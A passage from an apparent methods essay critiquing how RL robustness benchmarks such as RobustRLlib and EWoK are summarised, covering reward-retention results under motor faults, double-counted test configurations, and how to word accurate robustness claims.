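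| Hopper | 64% | 67% | 15% | 14% |
| HalfCheetah | 72% | 83% | 6% | 58% |
| Ant | 69% | 74% | below zero | 25% |

The results support the conclusion well for worst-case errors on HalfCheetah and the Ant, but on the Hopper both the offline and online policies lost nearly all their reward. For random errors the differences are much smaller, and on HalfCheetah the offline policies still scored higher than the online ones (7,756 against 5,997). The summary could easily mislead an engineer choosing between the two kinds of policy for ordinary motor faults.

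Large counts of test conditions can also mislead. Chen and colleagues describe RobustRLlib as an evaluation over 273 configurations. That total includes 94 cases in which the same change to the same task is counted twice, once for online methods and once for offline ones. This is a reasonable way to count experiments, since different policies face each test, but the benchmark covers closer to 180 kinds of change, most of which alter a single factor.

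A method's stated purpose also needs testing. In RobustRLlib's Hopper tests, described earlier, a method's intended target did not reliably predict where it did best, and the best offline method changed from one kind of disturbance to another. Chen and colleagues add that the ranking depends on the task and the exact form of the disturbance, so their result may not carry over to other robots.

They also report that methods designed for changed dynamics performed best in the main grid, where nearly all the changes are to dynamics. That would suggest that a method's intended target is of some use in predicting where it will do well. Among the online methods, however, those designed for changed dynamics beat the standard average by 9.6 points and those with an altered learning rule beat it by 9.5, a difference far too small to separate them. The gap is slightly larger when each method is compared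 with its own base algorithm, at 6.6 points against 5.5, but those intervals also overlap heavily.

An accurate claim needn't be much longer than a vague one. For EWoK, it could read: "On Cartpole and three Walker tasks, policies trained with EWoK generally lost less reward than standard policies when we changed one parameter at a time." This includes the tasks, the comparison and the kind of change, so a reader who needs a policy that tolerates two simultaneous changes can see that nobody has tested that yet.
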